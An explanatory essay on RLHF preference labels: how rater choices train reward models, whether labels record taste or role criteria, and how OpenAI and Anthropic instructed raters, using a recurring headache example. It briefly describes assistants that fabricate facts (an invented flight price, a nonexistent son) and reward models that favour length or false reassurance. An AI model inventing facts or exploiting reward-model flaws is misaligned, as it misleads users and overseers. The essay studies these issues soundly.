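# What human preference ratings of AI outputs measure: criteria for the assistant's role and personal taste

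## How raters' choices become training data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only this first training, gave the right name and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

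Part of that further training uses people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce more of the kind of output that raters chose. Many papers call raters annotators or labelers. A preference label is a record that a rater chose one output over another or scored it higher.

Raters are often instructed to judge whether an output is helpful, truthful or harmless, which means judging how well it does an assistant's job. The word "preference" suggests that the label records what the rater likes, but a rater can dislike an answer and still think it does that job better. Anyone who collects or inherits such labels therefore needs to know whether they record personal taste or judgements about the assistant's job.

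### From a choice to a trained assistant

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that contractors had written for roughly 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer produces a single number, the score, instead of words. Training adjusts the model until the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher score.

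In the last step, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the earlier model limited how much the assistant could shift towards answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect. Developers can repeat the cycle, with raters comparing outputs from the newest version.

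Raters don't see the answers in that last step, so the reward model scores them in place of all the raters. If the chosen answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, even on prompts no rater read and even if no rater meant to reward length.

Training recipes vary. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists a separate step for combining labels, for instance by majority vote, when several raters have judged the same output. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model, but the labels matter as much as in the original recipe.

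AI graders now do much of the labelling. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert says a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent. He adds that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people still create the benchmarks and reference labels used in evaluation. Some research supports sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to machines.

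### The Bradley–Terry formula

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The formula follows from assuming that each answer has a positive strength, p_A or p_B, and that the chance of choosing A is A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the formula above, in which two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen.

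Suppose that raters choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons, so the odds of choosing A are three to one. Under the formula, the odds equal exp(r_A − r_B), so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If raters chose A 90% of the time, the gap would be about 2.2.

The reward model reaches such a gap through repeated corrections that reduce a penalty. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.29 for each label for A and 1.39 for each label for B, an average of 0.56 over the hundred comparisons. This is the lowest average that any gap can give. A gap of zero gives an average of 0.69, and a gap of 3 gives 0.80 because the penalty for each of the 25 labels for B is much larger. When a pair has only one label, there is no percentage to match, so the gap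 depends on what the pair has in common with others in the data.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 5.1 and 4.0 fit the 75 choices exactly as well as 1.1 and 0. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point by convention, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A high score does not show that an answer is good enough. A rater's choice does not show this either because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

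The other property is that the fitted gap is 1.1 whatever produced the 75%. Every rater might lean towards A and choose it three times out of four. Three quarters of the raters might be certain of A and the rest certain of B. Or all the raters might agree about both answers but have understood the task differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the formula accommodates a noisy or unreliable labeler. This makes fitting easier, but only because the formula treats every source of variation alike. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that a choice made in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that the same percentage can also come from raters with no view, or from how the answers were worded and ordered.

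### One pair of answers, three questions

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has had a headache most mornings for two weeks, has never had them before, and is frightened it might be a brain tumour. The assistant produces two answers.

Answer A is five paragraphs long. It opens with sympathy, explains that tension, poor sleep and too little water cause most headaches, offers a breathing exercise and a bedtime routine, and ends by telling her she has nothing to worry about.

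Answer B has three sentences. It says that tumours are a rare cause of headaches, but that a new headache that keeps coming back in the mornings needs a doctor's examination. It says she should book an appointment this week, and go to an emergency department at once if she becomes confused, weak on one side or unable to speak clearly.

A rater sees both outputs and marks her judgement on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Her rating depends on which question she thinks she is answering.

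| Question | What the label records | This rater's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like more? | Her personal taste | A much better |
| Which better meets the criteria for an assistant: accurate, and directing people to care when they need it? | Her judgement against a role criterion, a stated standard for how an assistant should behave | B much better |
| Which would most users choose? | Her prediction about other people | A slightly better |

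The three marks are consistent with each other. She worries about her own health and finds the long answer comforting, but she can also see that its last line makes a promise nobody could make from a short message. She suspects most people would enjoy reading it, though some would lose patience by the third paragraph.

A second rater, a nurse who cannot stand padding, might mark B on both of the first two questions. His taste and the criteria both favor B, so his label could reflect either one. Agreement between a label and the criteria is therefore weak evidence that the rater applied them. An investigator can learn more from pairs like this one, where the criteria and a common taste favor different answers, than from pairs where one answer is better in every respect.

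Actual instructions mix these questions or leave them open. Coyne gives wordings that would make the question clear, such as "Which best fits company policy?" or a question about what most people would find offensive. He contrasts them with an overall instruction from the InstructGPT project to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. He argues that a rater who reads that instruction may not know whether to apply the company's policy, her community's standards or her own sense of the words. Ouyang and colleagues also asked their raters to infer what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted, which is a narrower question than what most users would choose. They acknowledge that the raters were not the people who wrote the prompts and could guess wrong. For example, one rater may read the headache message as a plea for comfort and another as a request for advice.

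Even when raters are asked to judge only by the criteria, the criteria may not settle which answer they should choose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Its three principles are accuracy, referral to experts and reducing the patient's anxiety. The candidate replies range from telling the user to see a doctor now, with diabetes and a brain tumour listed among the possible causes, to assuring the user that they are certainly healthy. All three principles are desirable, and the reply a rater should prefer depends on how she ranks them. Similarly, if "reduce anxiety" were added to the criteria for the headache question without a stated weight, a rater could again justify choosing Answer A.

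### Constructs and instructions

Designers of psychological tests distinguish the construct, the quality a test is meant to measure, from the indicator, the question or task used to measure it. "Which answer is more helpful?" is an indicator, and it could reflect any of several constructs. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. In the headache pair, the first rater would prefer B and the second would prefer A. The third could choose either, because A suggests more actions but B includes the one that matters.

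A rater who always reads "helpful" as "supportive" will give the same label if she sees the same pair again next month, so a consistency check will not reveal the problem. Her labels measure something real, but it is a different construct from the one the designers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the usual pipeline as resting on three assumptions: that each rater has a preference about the outputs, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Her case violates the second assumption but not the first.

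Designers have some control over this through the instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own view, so the labels work like a detailed survey of what different people believe. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to set their own views aside and apply one standard written out in guidelines. In the paper's hate speech example, a descriptive prompt reads "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and a prescriptive one "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Descriptive instructions suit a researcher who wants to study how opinions differ, while a company that has to enforce a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

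In the headache example, the question about liking is descriptive and the question about criteria is prescriptive. The question about most users doesn't fit neatly into either category. The rater sets her own taste aside, as she would under prescriptive instructions, but she has no written standard to apply. She is estimating a fact about users that someone could check by asking them.

Röttger and colleagues don't consider either kind better in general, but they criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two. In such a project, some raters report their own views and others apply what they assume the standard to be. The resulting labels are neither an interpretable survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

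### What the data leave out

Most of the context behind a rater's choice is lost by the time the labels reach the reward model. A training example normally consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The question the rater was answering is in a separate document, if anyone wrote it down, and her reasons are usually not recorded. Buyl and colleagues also point out that the choice alone does not preserve the rater's rationale or show how she balanced conflicting principles.

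Training often leaves out even the information that raters do supply. Developers commonly reduce graded marks to a plain choice before training. For the rater in the table, "A much better" on the first question and "A slightly better" on the third both become "A chosen, B rejected", so the data no longer distinguishes her own strong liking from her hesitant guess about other people. Meta tried to use the strength of the choice when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a larger score gap where raters had marked a larger difference. According to Lambert, it removed this requirement in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The InstructGPT raters also marked whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, made things up or gave harmful advice, but the formula that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the reward model contains only the prompt and the two answers.

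Outsiders can seldom find the missing information in published material. As of 2026, Lambert reports, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences they are given or fall back on their own values. In the headache example, if a developer finds "A chosen, B rejected" in a purchased dataset, the rater may have ignored the criteria, weighed comfort heavily among them, or been asked what users enjoy and answered correctly.

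## Deciding which standard the ratings should record

A team that collects its own labels can decide in advance which question raters will answer, while someone who inherits labels can only guess which question was answered. The team has to decide whether raters should report what they would like to receive or judge how well an answer fills the assistant's role. If it chooses the role, it also has to decide whose understanding of the role counts when a rater and the company disagree about an answer.

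The research literature offers limited guidance. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

### Good as an assistant's answer

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers misdescribe the labels they collect. Developers typically ask raters how well an answer follows the user's instructions, or whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than which answer they would enjoy receiving. A rater who answers such a question is judging how good the answer is as an assistant's answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a goodness-of-a-kind judgement. The rater can make it without thinking that the answer is good overall or good for her.

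If labels express such judgements, they are preferences only in a derivative sense. The rater ranks B above A because B comes closer to a norm for assistants, and she might reverse the ranking under a different norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat labels as data from which a machine can approximately learn the norm. In their view, RLHF already trains assistants towards norms for their role, though developers describe it as training on human preferences. They cite the InstructGPT paper, in which OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

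Philosophers had studied this kind of goodness long before anyone collected such labels. In his 1956 paper *Good and Evil*, Geach distinguished two kinds of adjectives. "This is a red book" can be divided into two claims, that this is a book and that it is red, and Geach called adjectives that allow this predicative. "This is a big flea" can't be divided in the same way. If it could, a big flea would be a big animal, since every flea is an animal. The meaning of "big" depends on the noun, and Geach called such adjectives attributive. *Good and Evil* also gives the example of a forged banknote, which is not a banknote.

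Geach held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so even someone who just says "that's good" must have some noun in mind. Judith Jarvis Thomson later defended a similar view, notably in *Normativity* (2008), and both philosophers concluded that nothing is simply good. Others think "good" can sometimes stand alone. The argument about labels holds in either case, because it requires only that "good" often means good of a kind. Zhi-Xuan's team does not cite Geach or Thomson, but its distinction is close to theirs.

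If the rating screen asks only which answer is "better", each rater has to decide what kind of message to judge. Answer A to the headache question, the long and soothing one, might be a good message from a friend at bedtime, but its closing promise is a serious fault in an assistant's answer. If one rater judges A as a friend's message and another judges it as an assistant's answer, they may give different ratings without really disagreeing.

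### The question asked and the question answered

We can infer what a label means from the wording of the question only if we assume that raters answer the question they are shown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support their account by quoting questions that developers use. These quotations are good evidence of what developers want to know, but weaker evidence of how raters choose.

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, are asked which headache answer is more helpful, and both give the same label, A, for different reasons. Ana likes to be comforted and picks the answer she would enjoy, so she is reporting her taste. Ben asks himself what an assistant is for and decides that a frightened person needs calming before anything else. He has made a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, although the company may reject his idea of the role.

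The company would have to correct them differently. A written definition of "helpful" that puts medical safety before comfort should change Ben's choice, because he was trying to apply a standard but didn't have the company's. It may not change Ana's if she never consults it. She may not notice that she is reporting her taste, since a person who finds comfort helpful can sincerely call whatever comforts her "helpful".

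Undefined criteria are a particular problem for a role as new as the AI assistant's. Most people know what a knife is for, so a request for a good knife needs little explanation. But people use AI assistants as tutors, editors, search engines and companions, and a good companion might give Answer A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive list of criteria for a general-purpose assistant, and think society will have to decide on one collectively. Until somebody writes the criteria down, raters asked to judge an answer as an assistant's answer have no agreed standard to apply.

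Even a familiar word such as "helpful" takes several steps to apply. On their analysis, a person has to estimate the goal of whoever is being helped and then judge whether the action served that goal. Raters who read the headache message differently disagree about the goal. Two raters who agree that the woman wants to know whether she is ill may still disagree about whether three blunt sentences serve that goal.

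None of this refutes the view that developers *should* train assistants towards norms for the assistant's role. Ana's label is a counterexample only to the claim that existing labels already express such norms. A developer who thinks assistants should learn these norms has a reason to find and correct labels like hers.

### The case for satisfying users

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize what they call the preferentist approach. It holds that preferences adequately represent a person's values, and that an AI system is aligned with her if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible. Under this approach, a system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

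There are good reasons for ratings to record users' own preferences. An assistant exists to serve its user, and if she understands an answer and is satisfied with it, a company that thinks she should have wanted something else should explain why to her. People's choices are also observable, whereas norms for assistants are open to dispute, and whoever writes the norms gains influence over everyone who uses the product.

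The approach also has a formal argument behind it, from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a number can represent how much each of them values an outcome. Suppose also that everyone holds the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Then the value the system puts on an outcome x must be a weighted sum of the values people put on it:

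U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not specify the weights, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the assumptions, mainly because people often have no settled ranking between very different goods. They also point out that the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, and that developers may be collecting something else. In their example, most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up those answers measures expected enjoyment, not whether the same people, with the law and the writers in mind, think a company should offer such a model.

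A preferentist would have little use for Ana's taste unless it resembled the users' tastes. He cares about the preferences of the woman with the headaches and others like her, and Ana is a contractor reading someone else's message. He needs raters who can predict what users want, or a sample of raters whose tastes are close enough to the users' to stand in for them.

The main objection to preferentism is that a user's preferences are not a stable target. They change with circumstances, conflict, and adapt to whatever is available, including addictive or oppressive surroundings. A developer can partly address this by aiming at what the user would want if she knew more. The woman with headaches might well prefer Answer B once she learned that reassurance could delay an examination. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this remedy covers only changes that come from learning. When someone's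 tastes drift for other reasons, neither the earlier nor the later tastes are better informed.

The assistant may also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences, so satisfaction alone cannot show whether a system respects its users or has shaped what they want. If an assistant soothes people every evening, they may come to prefer soothing answers, and their later ratings will seem to confirm that soothing them was right.

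Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preference satisfaction with the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants and leaves hard choices to her. It respects the values behind her request, which can outweigh the request itself, and it may refuse to help her harm other people. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it uses them as information for doing its job.

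This reply is more convincing for an assistant that someone uses for months than for one used in a single exchange. Its proponents concede that training on a single score is reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value against another. If a user asks for a short toast for a friend's birthday, a good answer is little more than one she would be glad to read out. For the headache question, the answer that best relieves the user tonight differs from the one that best serves her interest in seeing a doctor. A team can therefore give users' satisfaction most of the weight for some prompts and much less for others, as long as it tells raters which prompts are which.

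### Three jobs a rater might have

Suppose a company has chosen criteria for the assistant's role, but a rater marks Answer A as more helpful when the company's staff would choose Answer B. The company could correct her label or learn from it. Coyne argues that the right response depends on why the company consulted raters. He describes three reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

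Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. A rater should choose as she thinks they would, and if the designers disagree with her label, they have no reason to keep it. They should select raters who are likely to reproduce their judgements, and can drop those who diverge too far. Extension goes well with prescriptive instructions, and the natural question to ask raters is which answer best fits company policy. The designers can then check the ratings against gold labels they set themselves. When several raters judge the same pair, the team usually needs to record only a single verdict, since it can treat disagreement as noise around the designers' judgement.

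When the designers treat labels as evidence, a label gives them a reason to change their own minds. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, and the two require very different procedures.

For a question of fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the team should choose raters who know the subject and ask them to use what they know. Agreement among them suggests that their answer is correct. Taking the majority verdict can also be defended, by an argument that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 35% of the time, so adding more raters who are usually wrong about medicine would make the labels worse.

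For a question about a community, such as whether people find an expression offensive, the team can recruit people who are good at judging what others think. More commonly, it will recruit a representative sample and treat the members' own views as the data. The members need not agree. If 60% find the expression offensive, that percentage is the result, and reducing it to "offensive" loses most of the information. Gold labels written by the designers would be inappropriate because the team is not trying to measure the designers' opinion.

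Authority is the least familiar of the three. Here the raters' choice gives the company a reason to act because of who the raters are, as a legislature's vote does, whether or not the choice matches some independent truth. A single contractor lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a random or representative group can acquire it if the company has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by the group's choice. The question should make clear that raters are making a decision, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a given output. Because the group is setting the standard, neither agreement between raters nor agreement with gold labels is a sensible test of its ratings. Majority rule is a plausible way to settle disputes within the group, though it needs further defence where the same minority keeps losing.

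One objection is that the company hires these raters, writes their questions and can ignore their answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies that can oversee the government itself. The comparison holds only if the company doesn't interfere with the raters. A government agency is usually backed by law, but a company can quietly discard a dataset it dislikes.

The reason for consulting raters also determines what kind of diversity the group needs. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, they can resemble the designers. If they are meant to show public opinion, the group must include each part of the population in the right proportion. If the aim is to discover what might harm people, Coyne prefers a wide range of raters to a proportional one, since people exposed to a harm often recognise it when outsiders do not. If the raters are meant to have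 authority over the standard, the group must be representative because that is what entitles it to decide.

How to treat personal taste also depends on the rater's role. Ana's liking for comfort is an error if her job is to apply company policy or judge medical accuracy. If she belongs to a sample meant to show what users enjoy, her liking is what the team wants to record. If she belongs to a group with authority, she ought to consider what the assistant should do for everyone, but the company could not overrule her merely because it suspected that taste had influenced her vote.

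### Published projects

Coyne finds all three models in published work. He classes InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. When choosing raters, they also favoured applicants who agreed with their labels. Two earlier OpenAI projects belong in the same group. In 2019, researchers gave raters about 100 of their own example comparisons. In 2020, researchers defined the task as producing the best possible summaries in their own judgement.

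His examples of evidence are Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue system from the same year. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter the raters by agreement, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. DeepMind asked Sparrow's raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against giving financial advice.

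The Sparrow classification is debatable. Whether an answer contains financial advice may be a matter of fact, but the designers chose the rule, and a rater who applies it to a new case also extends the designers' judgement. The Anthropic project is a difficulty for the argument about goodness of a kind. Its raters answered questions about named criteria, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise, but they were free to interpret those criteria, so they could choose in either Ana's way or Ben's.

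Projects built on authority are rarer. Coyne cites jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and lets a developer decide which groups determine the result and in what proportions. Its designers argued that no system could satisfy every user, so somebody had to choose. He also cites a 2024 training method that prioritizes the groups a model serves worst, which its designers defended on grounds of fairness.

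The same questions arise when an AI grader replaces the raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the company writes principles and a language model applies them. Coyne treats the choice of principles as extension. The grader learned how to read a word such as "harmful" from its training text, so its reading reflects a mixture of community usage and other people's moral thinking. In a later variant, a group of outsiders chosen to be representative selected the principles, so the grader extended that group's judgement instead of the company's.

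### Mixtures that work and mixtures that fail

Coyne argues that raters cannot follow a company's policy, track the truth and speak for the public all at once, because the first role (extension) is incompatible with the third (authority). Raters have authority only if their judgement is independent of the designers' wishes. A company removes that independence when it selects raters for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrides them when they deviate.

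Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because what the designers think is harmful can differ from what is harmful. They don't conflict when the designers want to follow the facts or the community's view. The designers should then select raters who are good at finding out those facts or that view, whether or not the raters resemble them. For example, if a company's policy on medical questions is "follow current medical guidance," its raters extend the policy by supplying medical evidence.

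A judgment can have authority and also be evidence of the truth. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Authority and accuracy can still conflict in ratings, because a rater who is trying to be right may mark a pair differently from one who is trying to represent her neighbours.

Coyne expects three kinds of failure, which can overlap, when a team combines incompatible models without noticing. The most general, which he calls self-defeat, occurs when one part of the procedure undoes another. For instance, a team that wants to learn community standards defeats its purpose if it removes raters who disagree with the designers. Minority views are likely to disappear as a result, because the procedure treats them as noise.

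Coyne finds minor cases in both of the best-known projects. Anthropic wanted its raters' independent judgement but ran a chat channel where staff discussed hard cases with them. OpenAI was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, but it asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups. Coyne does not think a coherent mixture can explain either decision. This seems too strict for OpenAI, because if its researchers wanted the model to avoid what those groups actually find offensive, his own exception would cover that question.

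Instructions that do not tell raters which job they have, such as InstructGPT's overall instruction, cause fragmentation. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little. This is plausible, but he has not tested it.

Misattribution occurs when a company misdescribes how it produced its ratings. For example, it might announce that experts or the public determined how its assistant behaves, when it had chosen raters who agreed with its staff and changed the labels it disliked. Coyne considers this especially serious because the raters then appear responsible for harmful answers, even though the company keeps control.

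### Splitting the headache question

Suppose that ten raters compare the two headache answers and six choose A. The result calls for a different response under each model.

| Model | Who should rate | A suitable question | What six to four for A would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People trained on the company's policy | Which answer best fits our policy on medical questions? | If the designers would choose B, six labels are wrong and need correcting |
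| Evidence about facts | Doctors and nurses | Given what you know, which answer gives sounder advice? | Weak evidence for A, and a reason to ask why clinicians are divided |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample of users | Which answer would you rather receive? | Roughly 60% of users would rather have A, though ten people give only a crude estimate |
| Authority | A random sample of the public | Which answer should the assistant give? | The assistant should give A, if the company has agreed to majority rule |

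Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and using the model that suits each one, rather than choosing one of these rows for the whole task. If a standard holds regardless of what anyone believes, raters should supply evidence about facts. If a community's beliefs make up the standard, as with offensiveness, raters should supply evidence about those beliefs. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, the company has to choose between extension and authority.

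A company has some right to decide how its own product talks, which favours extension for matters of style. Extension also leaves responsibility clearly with the company. Concerns about democratic legitimacy favour authority for contested public questions. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

For the headache pair, clinicians could judge whether each answer is accurate and conveys the right urgency. Coyne recommends the same approach for a question about medication dosage, arguing that designers know no more about it than the raters do. This requires raters with medical training, since a general pool of contractors may know no more than the designers. The company could decide how warm and how long the answers should be, perhaps after asking a sample of users what they like. Ana could then mark A as more comforting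 without also having to call it more helpful, and the data would record her preference as taste.

Rating each dimension separately costs more, and at some point extra dimensions will stop being worth the expense. Coyne cites earlier experiments in which labels for separate aspects gave better results than overall labels. The company must still combine the dimensions to train one assistant, which is a harder problem. Suppose answer A scores 2 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for comfort, while answer B scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for comfort. With equal weights they tie at 3.5, so even a small change in the weights decides which one wins.

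An overall label also depends on such a weighting, but each rater applies her own and nobody sees it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention separate reward models whose weights change with the context, so that accuracy could count for more in medical conversations than in requests for a bedtime story. They also describe an ordering in which some values take absolute priority over others. If accuracy took priority over comfort, for example, no amount of comfort would make up for a false promise about a tumour.

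Someone has to set the weights or priorities. Coyne doesn't say who should, only that a company can settle this too by extension, evidence or authority. If the company sets them itself, it is choosing between A and B by its own judgement, even when doctors and users supplied every score. The company would then be wrong to attribute the choice to the doctors.

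## Writing instructions for raters

Once a team knows what its labels should record, it has to explain this to the raters, who may compare hundreds of pairs of responses. An instruction like "Choose the better response" leaves most of this unexplained.

Instructions first need to specify whose standpoint the rater should take, such as her own, that of the user who wrote the message, that of a typical user or that of someone applying company policy. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two prompts for an AI grader that illustrate the difference. In one, the grader reads a question from the forum site Reddit and predicts which of two answers readers would upvote, after being told that people often upvote answers because they are interesting or entertaining. In the other, the grader uses its "overall judgement" to decide whether an answer is harmful,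 and considers whether it gives consequential advice "without modesty or care". Answer A to the headache question, with its long reassurance, could easily get more upvotes and still be judged harmful.

The team also has to choose between one overall question and a separate question for each criterion. It has to define the criteria, say which takes priority when they conflict, and tell raters what to do when two answers seem equally good or the user's request is unclear. If the instructions omit any of this, each rater will decide it for herself. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all described their instructions in 2022, and their choices were very different.

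### OpenAI's definitions and priorities

Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT's raters a definition and examples of each criterion. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise instead of saying that the reasons are unclear. A harmless output doesn't harm people, property, the environment or institutions, for example by giving "bad real-world advice".

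These definitions narrow the choice between the headache answers. Answer A's five paragraphs might count as rambling, and its promise that the woman has nothing to worry about is misleading and probably bad advice. The definitions don't settle whether she wants comfort or wants to find out if she is ill.

OpenAI told raters that when these criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. A rater should make an exception only if one output is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a "high stakes" subject such as medical advice, therapy or loan applications. Suppose a rater thinks that Answer A is much more helpful because it calms the woman down, and that its promise is only a small exaggeration. The rater must still choose Answer B, because the subject is medical. If a similar exaggeration appeared in advice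 about removing a stain from a shirt, the rater should choose the more helpful answer.

However, these instructions come from the final evaluations. When raters labelled the training data, OpenAI had them prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who found Answer A more helpful should therefore have marked A in the training data and B in the evaluation. Anyone who used the published excerpt to interpret the training labels would get the raters' priorities wrong.

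Ouyang and colleagues write that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. They put helpfulness first in training because the opposite order required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. Their reasons are understandable, but the training labels therefore did not record the standard the team used to judge the model in the end.

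Early in the project, raters also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this criterion because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. Toxic language is harmful in a chatbot, for example, but can be useful to someone training a toxicity detector. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text and the assistant's role alone, such as whether an output denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

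Raters could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and they marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The ranking screen encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. If two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In other borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help them.

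That last question mixes taste with the role, because it mentions the assistant's job but also asks the rater to imagine herself as the customer and consult her own wishes. Ana, the rater who likes comfort, could follow it faithfully and choose Answer A. The instructions therefore still allow personal taste to influence the hardest cases, where the written criteria help least.

OpenAI's staff also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and amended the instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent. At least one inconsistency remained, in a separate test of toxic language where raters scored how naturally an output continued a given text. The instructions give a scale from 0 to 2, then define scores of 1, 4 and 7, and later treat a score of 2 as plausible, although 2 is close to the worst score on a seven-point scale. A pilot in which a few raters explain their scores aloud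 would probably catch such a mistake.

### Anthropic's raters as users

Anthropic took a much looser approach and largely let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) chose ordinary conversation as the task because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalize.

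A rater wrote her own message, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Because she was the user, she had to guess less about what the user wanted than OpenAI's raters did. But a rater who needs something to type might ask about headaches without having one, and she is then partly guessing what would help.

The raters had more guidance than this description suggests. Anthropic also gave them a page of expanded instructions with worked examples. They were to judge whether a response was an honest and reasonable attempt "to either directly help me" or to find out what the assistant needed to know. In one example, a rater asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, and the assistant quotes $317. The instructions call this response "terrible" because the assistant had no access to current fares. In another, the assistant recommends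 advice from its son Cody, who is good with animals. The instructions call this response dishonest because the assistant has no son. Anthropic therefore gave its raters a fairly strict criterion for how the assistant should behave with regard to invented facts.

The instructions left raters much more room for judgment on helpfulness. They say that the assistant should help as "a friend or subject-expert" would, but a friend and a doctor would write different replies to the headache message. They add that empathy may be part of helping someone in a difficult personal situation, and that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A rater could cite the remark on empathy for Answer A and the one on humility for Answer B. The remark on humility seems stronger here, because Answer A's promise is the opposite of humble, but the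 instructions don't rank the two.

Even the stricter guidance didn't always work. Anthropic told raters to view web links with great suspicion, yet they often preferred responses with broken links. Bai and colleagues say they hadn't expected much fact-checking, although the instructions asked for it. Most of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Anthropic paid them by the task, and the researchers note that this rewarded quick conversations. It may also have discouraged raters from opening links.

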